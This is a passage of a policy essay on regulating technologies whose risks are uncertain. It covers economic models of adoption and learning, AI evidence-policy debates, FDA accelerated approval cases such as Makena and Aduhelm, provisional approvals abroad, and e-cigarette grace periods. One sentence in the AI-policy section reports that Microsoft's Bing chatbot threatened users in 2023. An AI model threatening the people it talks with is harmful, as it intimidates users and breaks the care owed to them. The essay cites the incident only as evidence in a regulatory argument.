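Economists have published fuller models, and their advice differs largely because they assume different ways of learning about harm. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) also uses two periods. A planner chooses how widely society adopts AI in the first, and the probability of detecting harm equals the rate of adoption, so wider use brings faster learning. If the planner can reverse adoption, the best choice is to adopt fully or not at all. With the numbers above and no discounting of the future, full adoption is the better choice as long as the probability of harm is below 25%. A planner who could not learn would adopt only if that probability were below about 14%. A 10% pilot would have only a 10% chance of revealing the harm,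 too little to justify expanding it.

If adoption is irreversible, the planner in Gans's model limits the use of a technology that looks good on balance, in case evidence of harm emerges. The planner may also allow a little use of a technology that looks somewhat bad on balance, in order to learn more. Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers can find the harm without any public use. In that case, learning is never a reason to adopt a technology faster. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause. That advice fits the irreversible version of his model better than the reversible one, in which small trials are never the best choice.

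Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend adopting new technologies slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back, and a more capable technology does more damage. Society learns about the risk as time passes without a disaster, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

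Their numerical example starts with a 20% probability of disaster. A disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors that had adopted the technology would be unable to give it up. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is still to come falls to about 8%. This information arrives even if nobody uses the technology, so it is best to begin with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and extend the technology slowly. Full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because the potential damage would also grow faster.

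One policy Acemoglu and Lensman propose is a "regulatory sandbox" in which low-damage sectors may use the technology freely while the government keeps high-damage sectors out until a set date. This is not a supervised trial, and it is close to the opposite of using a sandbox to try out the risky cases first.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people learn about a technology's risks as time passes, even if few use it. If only widespread use could cause a disaster, twenty years without one, with hardly any users, would be little evidence that the technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn about the risk but might also increase it.

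Henry and colleagues add a firm with its own interests. The firm pays for tests before it sells the product, and information keeps arriving after launch. It earns the same whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would launch at once and never withdraw. The government can require approval, order withdrawal, or make the firm pay for harm. The best combination depends on how much a good product benefits everyone except the firm. If that benefit is small, the government should keep approval and withdrawal standards at their ideal level and use liability to discourage excessive experimentation. If the benefit is large, the firm would give up testing too soon, so the government should drop liability, approve more readily, and tolerate more bad news before ordering withdrawal.

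In a 2021 revision, Henry and colleagues applied this to COVID-19 vaccines and concluded that they should be approved earlier and without liability. This leniency rewards a firm for investing in something valuable to others, and a firm could earn the same reward for an old type of product. They also note that regulators find it hard to monitor drugs already on sale, which weakens the case for relying on later withdrawal.

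A firm can affect how easily regulators can reverse a decision. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, find that a regulator should block an activity with negative expected value only if undoing it later would cost enough. A firm that expects a later review therefore has a motive to raise that cost. Their example is Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp, which American and European authorities cleared in 2014. The European Commission had wrongly expected Facebook to struggle to match users across the two services, and Facebook later integrated them. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to undo the deal, but a judge ruled against the agency in November 2025.

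Even when reversal works, a firm may decide against launching something worthwhile because it fears that the regulator will later make it stop. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that in some of these cases, the regulator does better by promising not to conduct a second review.

Firms also affect whether anyone finds the harm. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, assume that a regulator can investigate only after launch, and that a firm that spends more on looking for harm has less to spend on making its product work. If the regulator leaves a product on sale while its harm is unknown, evidence of harm can only bring the firm fines, so the firm does not look. The firm has a reason to look if the regulator might otherwise ban the product without proof of harm, provided the fines would leave the firm some profit. Learning through use therefore works better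 when the regulator can credibly threaten to remove products whose safety remains unclear.

### Restraint, early control and demands for evidence

Thierer and Dickinson both want legislators to hold back from regulating new technologies. Thierer thinks technology changes too fast for Congress and the agencies to keep up, which is known as the pacing problem. He prefers "soft law", such as industry codes, technical standards, private certification and regulatory sandboxes. Dickinson puts more trust in the courts, because general laws on fraud, negligence and defective products already apply to new technologies. If nobody can tell why a self-driving car swerved, a court could hold the manufacturer liable without proof of fault, or require it to show that it took proper care.

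Dickinson also warns that new statutes invite capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. In 2018, California legislators hurried through a privacy law to head off a stricter ballot initiative. Industry lobbyists helped soften the law, and large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones. Dickinson concedes that the law still expanded users' rights. Companies can lobby as hard for an exemption as against a rule, so the danger of capture is not in itself a reason for lighter rules.

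Courts usually act only after an injury, and the victim normally has to show who caused it. Liability does little about small harms spread across millions of people, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

Parson also starts from the premise that little is known about new technologies, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. If serious harm could occur while governments wait for better knowledge, he wants them to step in earlier, with controls they can tighten or loosen as they learn, possibly including limits on some research. His example is gene-editing kits, which were already on sale to hobbyists for about $200. Once thousands of people have powerful tools at home, a government has few ways to control what they do. Parson admits that his approach would shift some power from elected bodies to technical experts.

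Thierer accepts precaution for harms that are, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. He and Parson therefore disagree partly about how many technologies pose such harms and what to do before anyone knows which ones do. Early controls are easier to justify if agencies will relax them when a technology proves safe, but Thierer's figures on old regulations show that American authorities seldom revisit their rules. This is a difficulty for Parson, because a mistaken restriction can be as hard to reverse as a mistaken approval.

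The dispute over evidence became sharper in AI policy. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, argues that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. All 17 also co-wrote a related article in *Science* in 2025 with three others.

Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence can prevent governments from getting it, because AI companies hold much of it. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules can require developers to register their models, assess the models' risks and report incidents. Thin evidence may justify postponing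 a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting duties sooner, since the reports would supply the missing evidence.

Opponents of tobacco regulation once made similar demands for proof. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to do nothing without "reasonably positive evidence". They also complain that five of the 17 researchers had not disclosed ties to industry. Both points are reasons to ask who gains from delay, but neither shows that the demand for evidence is mistaken in this case. The two groups want much of the same information. Bommasani's group called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but did not say what role regulators should play.

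Developers can object that reporting is a burden and may lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding work, such as risk assessments. They add that if the reports later persuade legislators to adopt stricter rules, the evidence will have served its purpose. The answer about burdens is less convincing for a small developer that has made no such promises.

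The two-period example can be used to value a reporting duty. Suppose the duty raises the chance of detecting a harmful product from 50% to 80%, and the regulator always removes what it detects. The value of full admission then rises from −2 to 1.6, so admitting the product with the duty is better than refusing it if the duty costs less than 1.6. If the regulator cannot remove the product, the reports add nothing to the value of admission.

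## Provisional approval of drugs on early evidence

The United States has more than thirty years of experience with letting products onto the market first and removing them later. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer or feel better. By the end of 2021 the agency had used it for 278 drug applications, according to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

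### From surrogate to confirmation

To qualify, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company must then show an effect on a surrogate endpoint or on an intermediate endpoint, which is an event that patients experience but that matters mostly because of what it leads to. For cancer drugs, the usual surrogate is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. If the FDA judges that the effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, it approves the drug and requires a confirmatory trial.

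The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if that trial verifies the benefit, and may withdraw the drug if the trial fails. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, stresses the word "may" in the statute. An approval continues after a failed trial unless the agency decides to end it.

The legal ground for accelerated approval is the patients' need, and a drug does not have to be new to qualify. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, examined 133 cancer approvals that the FDA had either converted to regular approval or withdrawn, of which 53 were new uses for drugs already on sale. Novelty matters because a drug that nobody has used for long, or not for this disease, has no record of how long patients survive on it. A new drug for hay fever would have the same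 gap in its evidence but could not use the route.

The evidence at approval is usually limited. In the 133 cases, the median trial had 130 patients. About two-thirds of the trials had no comparison group, and 84% used the response rate as their main measure. A tumour that shrinks can grow back, and a toxic drug can shrink a tumour while shortening the patient's life. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes the association between the common surrogate measures for cancer and survival or quality of life as weak to moderate.

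### Makena

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA had first approved its active ingredient, a synthetic hormone, for other uses in 1956. The evidence for the new use came from an American trial that enrolled women between 1999 and 2002, all of whom had previously given birth too early. *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate* describes the trial's design. Doctors gave 310 women the drug each week and 153 a placebo, and they stopped the trial early because the results looked so good. About 36% of the women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo.

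The planners had expected 37% of the placebo group to give birth early. The women on the drug had about that rate, so the apparent benefit came from an unusually high rate in the placebo group. That high rate may have been due to chance, or to these women being at especially high risk. The trial was also too small to show whether the babies were healthier. The FDA decided that fewer early births were reasonably likely to mean healthier babies, and granted accelerated approval on 3 February 2011.

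The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, randomly assigned 1,130 women to Makena and 578 to placebo. RAPS's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* reports that 11.0% of women on Makena and 11.5% on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks. For birth before 37 weeks, the rates were 23.1% and 21.9%, slightly worse with the drug. Babies in the Makena group were no healthier. The results came out in 2019, three years later than planned.

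The delay arose mainly because American women could already get the drug. According to EBSCO's *"Confirmatory trial" creates uncertainty about benefit of 17 alpha-hydroxyprogesterone*, doctors had begun prescribing pharmacy-made versions after the first trial, and the treatment had become standard care. A woman who had lost a baby had little reason to enter a study that might give her a placebo. The company recruited mostly abroad, and about 60% of the participants came from Russia and Ukraine.

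Covis, the last owner of Makena, defended keeping the drug on the market mainly by arguing that PROLONG had failed because it enrolled women at lower risk than those in the first trial. The low rate of early births in PROLONG's placebo group fits that explanation. But as Witten reports, the FDA's drug centre searched both trials for a group of patients in whom the drug worked better and found none. Covis also pointed to a high-risk subgroup of 87 women in PROLONG, using a new measure it chose after the trial. When the drug centre applied one of the company's other subgroup analyses to the first trial, it did not get the same result.

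An advisory committee had voted 9–7 for withdrawal in 2019. The drug centre did not propose it until October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing. The agency granted one in August 2021 and held it in October 2022, after more than a year of disputes over documents and procedure. This time the committee voted 15–0 that PROLONG had not verified a benefit, and 14–1 against leaving the drug on sale during another study. Some members said that nobody had proved Makena useless either, and one said the evidence was back at "square zero". Because the company bore the burden of proof, the lack of a verified benefit was enough to end the approval.

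Covis argued that a further trial would be easier to run if the drug stayed on the market. PROLONG suggests the opposite, and the committee's patient representative also gave reason to doubt Covis's claim when she said she would try to get the drug rather than accept random assignment. One member, however, thought withdrawal would make recruitment harder because women would doubt the drug.

The FDA withdrew Makena and its generic copies on 6 April 2023, about four years after the failed trial and twelve years after the approval. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, had spent nearly $700 million on the drug, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *One third of accelerated approvals have delayed confirmatory trials*.

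### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the procedure in December 2022, in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. By the date of approval, it must set the terms of the trial, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. The company must report progress every six months, and it breaks the law if it does not pursue the trial diligently.

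FDORA also replaced the formal hearing. The company still gets an explanation, a chance to meet the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal. The public can comment, and an advisory committee meets if the company asks for one and none has yet considered the matter.

The new procedure did not apply to Makena, because the FDA had already begun withdrawing it. If it had, it could have shortened the thirty months between the drug centre's proposal and the final decision, but not the year the agency took to make the proposal after its advisers' first vote. The power to demand an early start to the trial would not have helped, because PROLONG enrolled its first patient in 2009, more than a year before the approval. Enrolment targets might have exposed the problem sooner, but they could not have made American women more willing to join.

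Starting the confirmatory trial early probably helps in other cases. Tibau and colleagues found that a quarter of the cancer approvals had no confirmatory trial under way at the time of approval. Among the approvals that the FDA eventually withdrew, those without a trial under way lasted a median of 7.3 years, compared with 3.8 years for those with one. The medians come from 31 withdrawals, and the link between an early start and a drug's chance of confirmation disappeared once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

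### A dispute over the surrogate

The FDA and Makena's maker agreed about what the confirmatory trial had found, but the dispute over Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, began before approval and concerned the surrogate itself. Aduhelm removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 when they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis found slightly slower mental decline at the high dose in one trial but not in the other.

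In June 2021 the FDA approved Biogen's drug Aduhelm, although its advisers had voted against approval. The agency judged that removing amyloid plaque was reasonably likely to help patients, and it gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial. Critics objected that earlier drugs had also removed amyloid without helping patients. According to BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA's Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs*, a later inspector general's report found that the agency had overridden concerns from its reviewers or advisers and had relied on analyses outside the company's original plan. The report examined 24 accelerated approvals and treated Aduhelm as an outlier, according to Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program*.

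Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would give up Aduhelm, after poor sales and before any confirmatory result. By then a similar antibody, lecanemab, had slowed decline by 0.45 points on an 18-point scale over eighteen months in a trial of about 1,800 people. This result gives some support to the FDA's reasoning about amyloid, though doctors disagree about whether patients would notice such a small difference. It does not show that Aduhelm worked, because drugs that clear the same protein can differ in how much they clear, how soon, and with what side effects.

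### What became of the cancer drugs

Cancer drugs make up most accelerated approvals, and researchers have followed them in some detail. Researchers usually count indications (approved uses) rather than drugs, because one drug can treat several cancers. The three cohorts below overlap, so their findings are not independent.

| Study | Approved | Indications | Converted | Withdrawn | Still provisional |
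|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2013–2017 | 46 | 29 (63%) | 10 (22%) | 7 (15%) |
| Naci and colleagues | 2012–2020 | 90 | 51 (57%) | 16 (18%) | 23 (26%) |
| Tibau and colleagues | 1992–2022 | 167 | 102 (61%) | 31 (19%) | 34 (20%) |

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) reviewed every cancer indication that received accelerated approval from the FDA from 2013 to 2023. For the 46 indications with more than five years of follow-up, they counted a benefit only if a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. Of these, 20 met that standard, 19 had trials that had not shown a benefit, and 7 still had no results after a median of 6.3 years.

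The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46, so at least nine drugs gained regular approval without evidence that they helped patients live longer or better. The researchers found that, of all 48 conversions in the full eleven years, the FDA based 19 on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time a patient lives without the cancer growing) and seven on tumour response. It made the remaining conversion although the drug's confirmatory trial had failed.

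An FDA spokesperson replied that "the overwhelming majority of products have shown clinical benefit in confirmatory trials", according to BioSpace's *AACR: Study Suggests Accelerated Approval Doesn't Always Lead to Clinical Benefit*. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as clinical benefit. The agency accepts a longer time without tumour growth as a benefit in itself, and for some patients it is, because a growing tumour can cause pain. But even by that standard, the agency had granted regular approval to 29 of the 39 indications it had ruled on, about three in four, which is a clear majority but still leaves many failures.

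Conversion to regular approval also ends the FDA's best chance of getting better evidence. Edward Cliff said in the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that once an approval is regular, it is harder for the agency to get further trials finished on time or to withdraw the drug. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval covered a different use from the original one, often for patients at an earlier stage of treatment. A trial in those patients can succeed without showing whether the drug helps the sicker patients for whom the FDA first approved it.

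The time to withdrawal seems to have improved. Liu and colleagues found that it fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 among drugs approved from 2013 to 2017. Part of that fall is an artefact, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have been on the market for 9.9 years by the time of the study, so the researchers could see only the quick withdrawals among the more recent approvals. But the FDA did become more active. HHS OIG reported that half of all withdrawals up to the end of 2021 took place in 2021, before Congress had passed FDORA.

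*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a 2025 study of 102 converted indications, found that drugs with a large benefit in their confirmatory trials gained regular approval faster. A company with a promising drug has good reason to finish its trial quickly, while one that expects bad results can keep selling its drug for as long as the trial continues. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025) reports that in four withdrawn indications studied by Hwang and colleagues, the first negative results appeared between 12 and 113 months after approval. A late trial is therefore some evidence against the drug, and an agency could treat it as such instead of granting more time.

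### The patients who gained time

These figures count drugs, and a cohort in which half the drugs fail could still be worth approving if the other half save enough lives. Naci and colleagues tried to measure the effect on survival among people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. They identified 90 cancer indications and estimated how many patients had received each drug between accelerated approval and either conversion or withdrawal, with a cut-off at the end of 2020. They then applied the survival results from the trials to those patients.

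About 179,000 people got early access, and together they gained some 76,000 years of life, an average of about five months each. The gains varied widely. Three approvals for melanoma and lung cancer produced 68% of the total. The melanoma patients gained about 1.6 years each, while the 31,000 breast cancer patients gained an average of 19 days, and the lymphoma drugs may have shortened lives. Of all the patients, 45% took a drug that later showed a survival benefit, and 17% took one that the FDA or its maker eventually withdrew.

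The estimate could be too low or too high. It counts no benefit from drugs without survival data, some of which probably help. When insurance records did not distinguish between similar uses of a drug, the researchers assigned patients to the use with the larger benefit, including for the melanoma drug nivolumab, one of the three big successes. They also assumed that without accelerated approval everyone would have waited until the actual date of conversion. But a company that could not yet sell its drug might have finished the trial sooner, so early approval may have saved less time than they assumed.

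Even so, a rule that refused every drug without survival data would have shortened the lives of thousands of melanoma and lung cancer patients by a year or more. The loss from the drugs that failed is partly financial. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts often treat as good value. When the researchers limited early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life gained fell to about $179,000. Most of the survival gain came early and from a few drugs, while drugs that did not extend life stayed on the market longer. For breast cancer, the average time to conversion or withdrawal was 16 months for drugs that extended life and 36 months for those that did not.

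The value of early approval therefore depends heavily on removing failures quickly, as in the two-period example. It also depends on choosing drugs well at the start. Tibau and colleagues found that two-thirds of the approvals had first trials that scored low on a European scale of clinical benefit, and that these drugs had more than four times the odds of withdrawal. The FDA could therefore have predicted some of the failures from the evidence it already had.

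### Approvals that expire

An accelerated approval in the United States lasts until someone withdraws it. Provisional approvals in the European Union and Japan expire on a set date, so if the evidence does not arrive, the company has to act to keep the approval, rather than the regulator having to act to end it.

| | US accelerated approval | EU conditional authorisation | Japan, regenerative products |
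|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Serious disease and an advantage over existing treatments | Unmet need, mainly in severe or rare diseases and emergencies | Type of product (living cells, gene therapies) |
| Evidence at approval | Effect on a surrogate or intermediate endpoint | Benefits judged to outweigh risks on incomplete data | Safety, and a likelihood that it works |
| Term | None | One year, renewable | Up to seven years |
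| If nobody acts | Sales continue | Authorisation lapses | Approval expires |

In Europe, a company must apply every year to renew a conditional authorisation, and regulators rarely refuse. Of 30 medicines that received one in the scheme's first ten years, from 2006 to 2016, 11 had moved to standard authorisation by the end of the period and 17 were still conditional. Companies had withdrawn the other two for commercial reasons, and regulators had revoked none.

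Refusing a renewal can be slow, too. Translarna received conditional authorisation in 2014 as a treatment for a form of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Further trials did not confirm that it worked. In September 2023 the European Medicines Agency's experts recommended against renewal, and they repeated this after the company appealed. The European Commission, which takes the final decision, sent the question back to them, and patients' families campaigned to keep the drug. The Commission ended the authorisation in March 2025, eighteen months after the first recommendation. The company had to apply for renewal every year, but officials still had to face parents whose sons were taking the only drug available.

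Japan's route comes closer to an exemption for novelty. Since 2014, its law has allowed conditional, time-limited approval for regenerative products because living cells vary from batch to batch and large trials are hard to run. A conventional pill for the same patients is not eligible, however great their need. National health insurance pays for the product while the company collects more data.

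The first two products to reach a final decision both failed. HeartSheet, made by Terumo, was a patch of the patient's own thigh-muscle cells that surgeons placed on a failing heart. Japan approved it in 2015 on a trial of seven patients and gave Terumo five years, later extended to eight, to confirm the benefit. In 2024 an expert panel concluded that the data did not show it worked. Collategene, a gene therapy from AnGes for leg ulcers caused by poor circulation, won conditional approval in 2019. AnGes withdrew its application for full approval in 2024, after the therapy's results in ordinary use did not match those of its earlier trial.

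Neither removal needed a hearing like Makena's, because the approvals would have ended anyway. But HeartSheet was on the market for almost nine years before the decision, and a firm deadline is of limited use if officials extend it. The data were also weaker than a randomized trial's, because if surgeons choose who gets the patch, the treated patients may differ from the others in ways that affect survival.

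In early 2026, Japan gave the same kind of approval to two products made from induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells that scientists have returned to a state from which they can become almost any tissue. Amchepry, from Sumitomo Pharma, replaces brain cells lost in Parkinson's disease. ReHeart, from the start-up Cuorips, is a sheet of heart muscle cells for severe heart failure, the condition HeartSheet was meant to treat. Their main trials had seven and eight patients, about as many as HeartSheet's, and no control groups. The new cells may well work better than thigh muscle, since they can become the type of cell the patient has lost. But the evidence from patients is no stronger than it was in 2015, and Japan's decision shows more confidence in the technology than its first two products justified.

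### Therapies for one patient

Unlike a drug such as Makena, a therapy built around one person's mutation can never be tested in a confirmatory trial. In November 2025 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biologics, proposed what they called a plausible mechanism pathway. AABB's *FDA Leaders Propose New Regulatory Pathway for Bespoke Therapies* (2025) describes their example, a baby who lacked a working version of an enzyme that the liver needs to clear ammonia from the blood. Doctors made a gene-editing treatment for the child's own mutation, and afterwards the child could eat more protein and needed less medication.

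The February 2026 draft guidance turned this proposal into the framework described in the first section, which uses records of untreated patients in place of a control group. According to PharmTech's *Impacts of FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework for Ultra-Rare Disease Therapies* (2026), the developer must aim the therapy at the cause of the disease and show that the therapy hit its target, for example that it edited the gene.

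Comparing treated patients with records of untreated ones largely replaces a controlled trial, and how well it does so depends on the disease. If only one untreated child in 20 ever improves in a certain way, the probability that two treated children would both do so by chance is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But if half of untreated patients stay stable for a year, two treated patients who stay stable are weak evidence, since this would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Five out of five would have to stay stable to bring the probability down to about 3%. These calculations also assume that the treated patients resemble those in the records and that nobody leaves out the cases that went badly.

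*US FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*, from the patient group Friends of Cancer Research, asks the FDA to make sure that therapies that only slow a disease can qualify, as well as those with dramatic effects. The concern is reasonable, but a small effect on a slow and variable disease is especially hard to detect without a control group. For those patients, approval under the framework may have to wait for longer follow-up or more cases.

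A drug's mechanism is also weaker evidence when the cause of the disease is in doubt. Scans showed Aduhelm clearing amyloid plaques, but nobody knew how far the plaques caused the symptoms. The framework guards against this by requiring a known biological cause, and a single faulty gene for a liver enzyme meets that requirement much better than amyloid does. The record of cancer drugs gives the requirement some indirect support. Tibau and colleagues found that the odds of withdrawal for drugs aimed at a specific genetic change in the tumour were about a quarter of those for other drugs.

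Safety is harder to infer from mechanism, because an editing tool that corrects the right gene can still cut the genome in the wrong place. RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products* explains that the FDA's second draft, from October 2026, covers products with several variants developed under a single application for clinical trials. Patients with the same disease but different mutations could receive versions of one therapy. Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies*, presents the draft as an approval framework for such subsets of patients.

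Pooling the variants would produce more safety data, but only about the parts they share. If 30 patients receive the same delivery particle and editing enzyme without a serious injury, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the risk of serious injury from those parts. Each variant also has its own guide, the short stretch of genetic code that steers the enzyme to the mutation, and that guide may have been tested in only one patient. Laboratory searches for stray edits can reduce the uncertainty about a guide's safety, but they cannot detect harm that appears ten years later. Long follow-up of every patient is therefore more important here than for an ordinary drug.

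Neither draft was final in early December 2026. The first had drawn 154 comments, and several groups wanted the FDA to extend the framework to diseases that are not ultra-rare, according to RAPS's *Pharma industry wants clarity on plausible mechanism program*. The FDA's comment period on the second closed on 27 November. Extending the framework would weaken its justification, because a company can run a randomized trial when a disease has several hundred patients. Evidence about mechanism would then replace a trial that was expensive but feasible.

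The standard for ordinary approval is moving in the same direction. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), Makary and Prasad also announced that the FDA would by default accept one well-controlled study plus supporting evidence, even for common diseases. The agency had traditionally expected two such studies. Makena's first trial was randomized, placebo-controlled and strongly positive, but a second trial found that the drug made no difference.

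## Grace periods and postponed rules

Makena's maker needed permission before it could sell the drug to prevent premature births, and afterwards it had to run a trial for the FDA. Other products reach the market with neither requirement because the rules for them come later. By the time officials consider regulating such a product, it usually has customers. They allow a grace period, during which people may use the product while its rules do not yet apply or are not enforced, and they often set an end date. As that date approaches, they either keep it or postpone it.

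### Four ways to hold rules back

A legislature can forbid an agency to write rules, as the US Congress has done for the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft. It can also pass rules that start later, as the European Union did with its AI Act, so firms at least know what to prepare for. A law can exempt products already on sale when it takes effect, sometimes for as long as their makers leave them unchanged. An agency can also decline to act against a product that remains illegal, as the FDA has done with e-cigarettes. American lawyers call this enforcement discretion.

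These devices differ most in what happens if nobody acts. A postponed law takes effect on its new date. A ban on rules expires, but the agency may then need years to write the rules. Protection for existing products lasts until the products change or disappear, and enforcement discretion lasts until the agency changes its policy or a court intervenes.

### E-cigarettes

In 2009 Congress required new tobacco products to get FDA authorisation before sale. The law applied to cigarettes immediately, but it would apply to e-cigarettes only if the FDA issued a rule extending it to them. The FDA issued that rule on 10 May 2016, about nine years after e-cigarettes went on sale in the United States. The maker of a new product must generally show that selling it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", taking into account smokers who might switch to it and non-smokers who might start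 using it.

The FDA's e-cigarette rule took effect on 8 August 2016 and covered about 25,000 products, including cigars and pipe tobacco. Makers of e-cigarettes already on sale that day had two years to submit applications. They could keep selling their products during that time and for another year while the FDA reviewed the applications. In May 2017 the agency extended the application deadline by three months. In August 2017 it moved the deadline to August 2022 and let products stay on sale for as long as the review took.

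Paediatricians and health groups sued. In May 2019 Judge Paul Grimm ruled that the FDA had exceeded its authority and that its delay had contributed to the steep rise in youth vaping, according to Tobacco Control Laws' case summary, *American Academy of Pediatrics, et al. v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019). He cancelled the 2022 deadline and had to set a new one because the earlier dates had passed. The plaintiffs asked for four months. The FDA objected that this would abruptly clear the market and might send former smokers back to cigarettes. In a July order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2019) adopted the agency's alternative of ten months to apply and one year for review.

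Adults had come to depend on the products during the grace period, and this became a reason to extend it. Yet the FDA also told the court that it had too little data to say whether e-cigarettes helped people quit smoking. The overdue applications could have supplied some of that evidence.

Manufacturers said they could not finish their applications without more formal guidance and that there were too few accredited laboratories. The FDA answered that it had authorised more than a thousand tobacco products since 2013 under the statute alone. But 1,070 of those had qualified by resembling an older product, and only 12 had been authorised through the full application. The FDA had published draft guidance for e-cigarettes in May 2016 and finalised it, largely unchanged, in June 2019. Manufacturers could have started from the draft, though a small firm had some reason to wait before paying for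 tests. Grimm found "a shockingly low rate of filings" and concluded that the industry would keep stalling without a deadline.

In March 2020 the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) told a federal judge that it would seek another 120 days because of the pandemic, and he moved the deadline for applications to the FDA from 12 May to 9 September. Companies applied for more than 6.5 million products, with one company accounting for about 4.5 million. A year later the FDA had ruled on about 93% of the applications, mostly by rejecting them, but not on those for Juul, the brand that had dominated the market during the rise in youth vaping. The agency rejected Juul's products in June 2022, suspended the rejection within weeks, and authorised them in July 2025, almost nine years after the rule took effect.

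The government's National Youth Tobacco Survey asks students whether they have vaped in the past month.

| Survey year | Application deadline at the time of the survey | High-school students who vaped |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | August 2018, then November 2018 | 11.7% |
| 2018 | August 2022 | 20.8% |
| 2019 | August 2022, until the ruling in May | 27.5% |
| 2020 | May 2020 | 19.6% |
| 2024 | Passed | 7.8% |

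The 2017 extension probably explains less of this rise than its critics suggest. Under the 2016 timetable, firms that did not apply could have faced enforcement from August 2018, and Juul would have had a reason to avoid attracting teenagers while the FDA was judging its products. But a company that applied in August 2018 could have kept selling until August 2019, and the survey had recorded its peak by then. In the terms of the two-period example, the survey detected the harm quickly, and the weak point was removing the product.

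Youth vaping then fell, although the market stayed largely illegal. In early 2020 the FDA prioritised enforcement against flavoured cartridges, the type Juul had sold, and many teenagers switched to flavoured disposables. In March 2026 the GAO (2026), which audits the government for Congress, counted more than 6,000 types of e-cigarette on sale, of which the FDA had authorised 39. Ali, Mahoney and Marynak found that unauthorised products made up 69.4% of dollar sales in December 2025.

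Bentley (2026), of the libertarian Reason Foundation, concludes in *Flavored vapes and pouches are abundant. Youth use is near record lows* that flavour bans are unnecessary. Glantz (2026), in *Pediatrics publishes 2025 NYTS results that highlight problems with FDA's permissive policy*, reports the same continuing decline in youth tobacco use but still faults the FDA for leniency. The decline shows that youth use can fall while flavoured products are easy to buy, but not that restrictions have no effect, since several other things changed at about the same time. Congress raised the legal age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019, an outbreak of lung injuries linked to vaping frightened users, and Juul withdrew most of its flavours.

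In May 2026 the FDA began another grace period, with no end date. Under its *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026), the agency generally will not act against an e-cigarette or nicotine pouch once the maker's application has passed initial checks and is awaiting a decision. Products in flavours other than tobacco qualify only if the application includes the data needed to judge their effect on public health. The new policy gives firms more reason to submit evidence than the 2017 extension did, which let them sell for five years before filing anything. But once a firm has filed, it benefits from a slow review because it can generally keep selling while it waits.

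*FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that senior officials in the agency's tobacco centre had not expected the decision. Paediatricians, health groups and parents sued the agency over it in July, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*, and the case was still pending in October.

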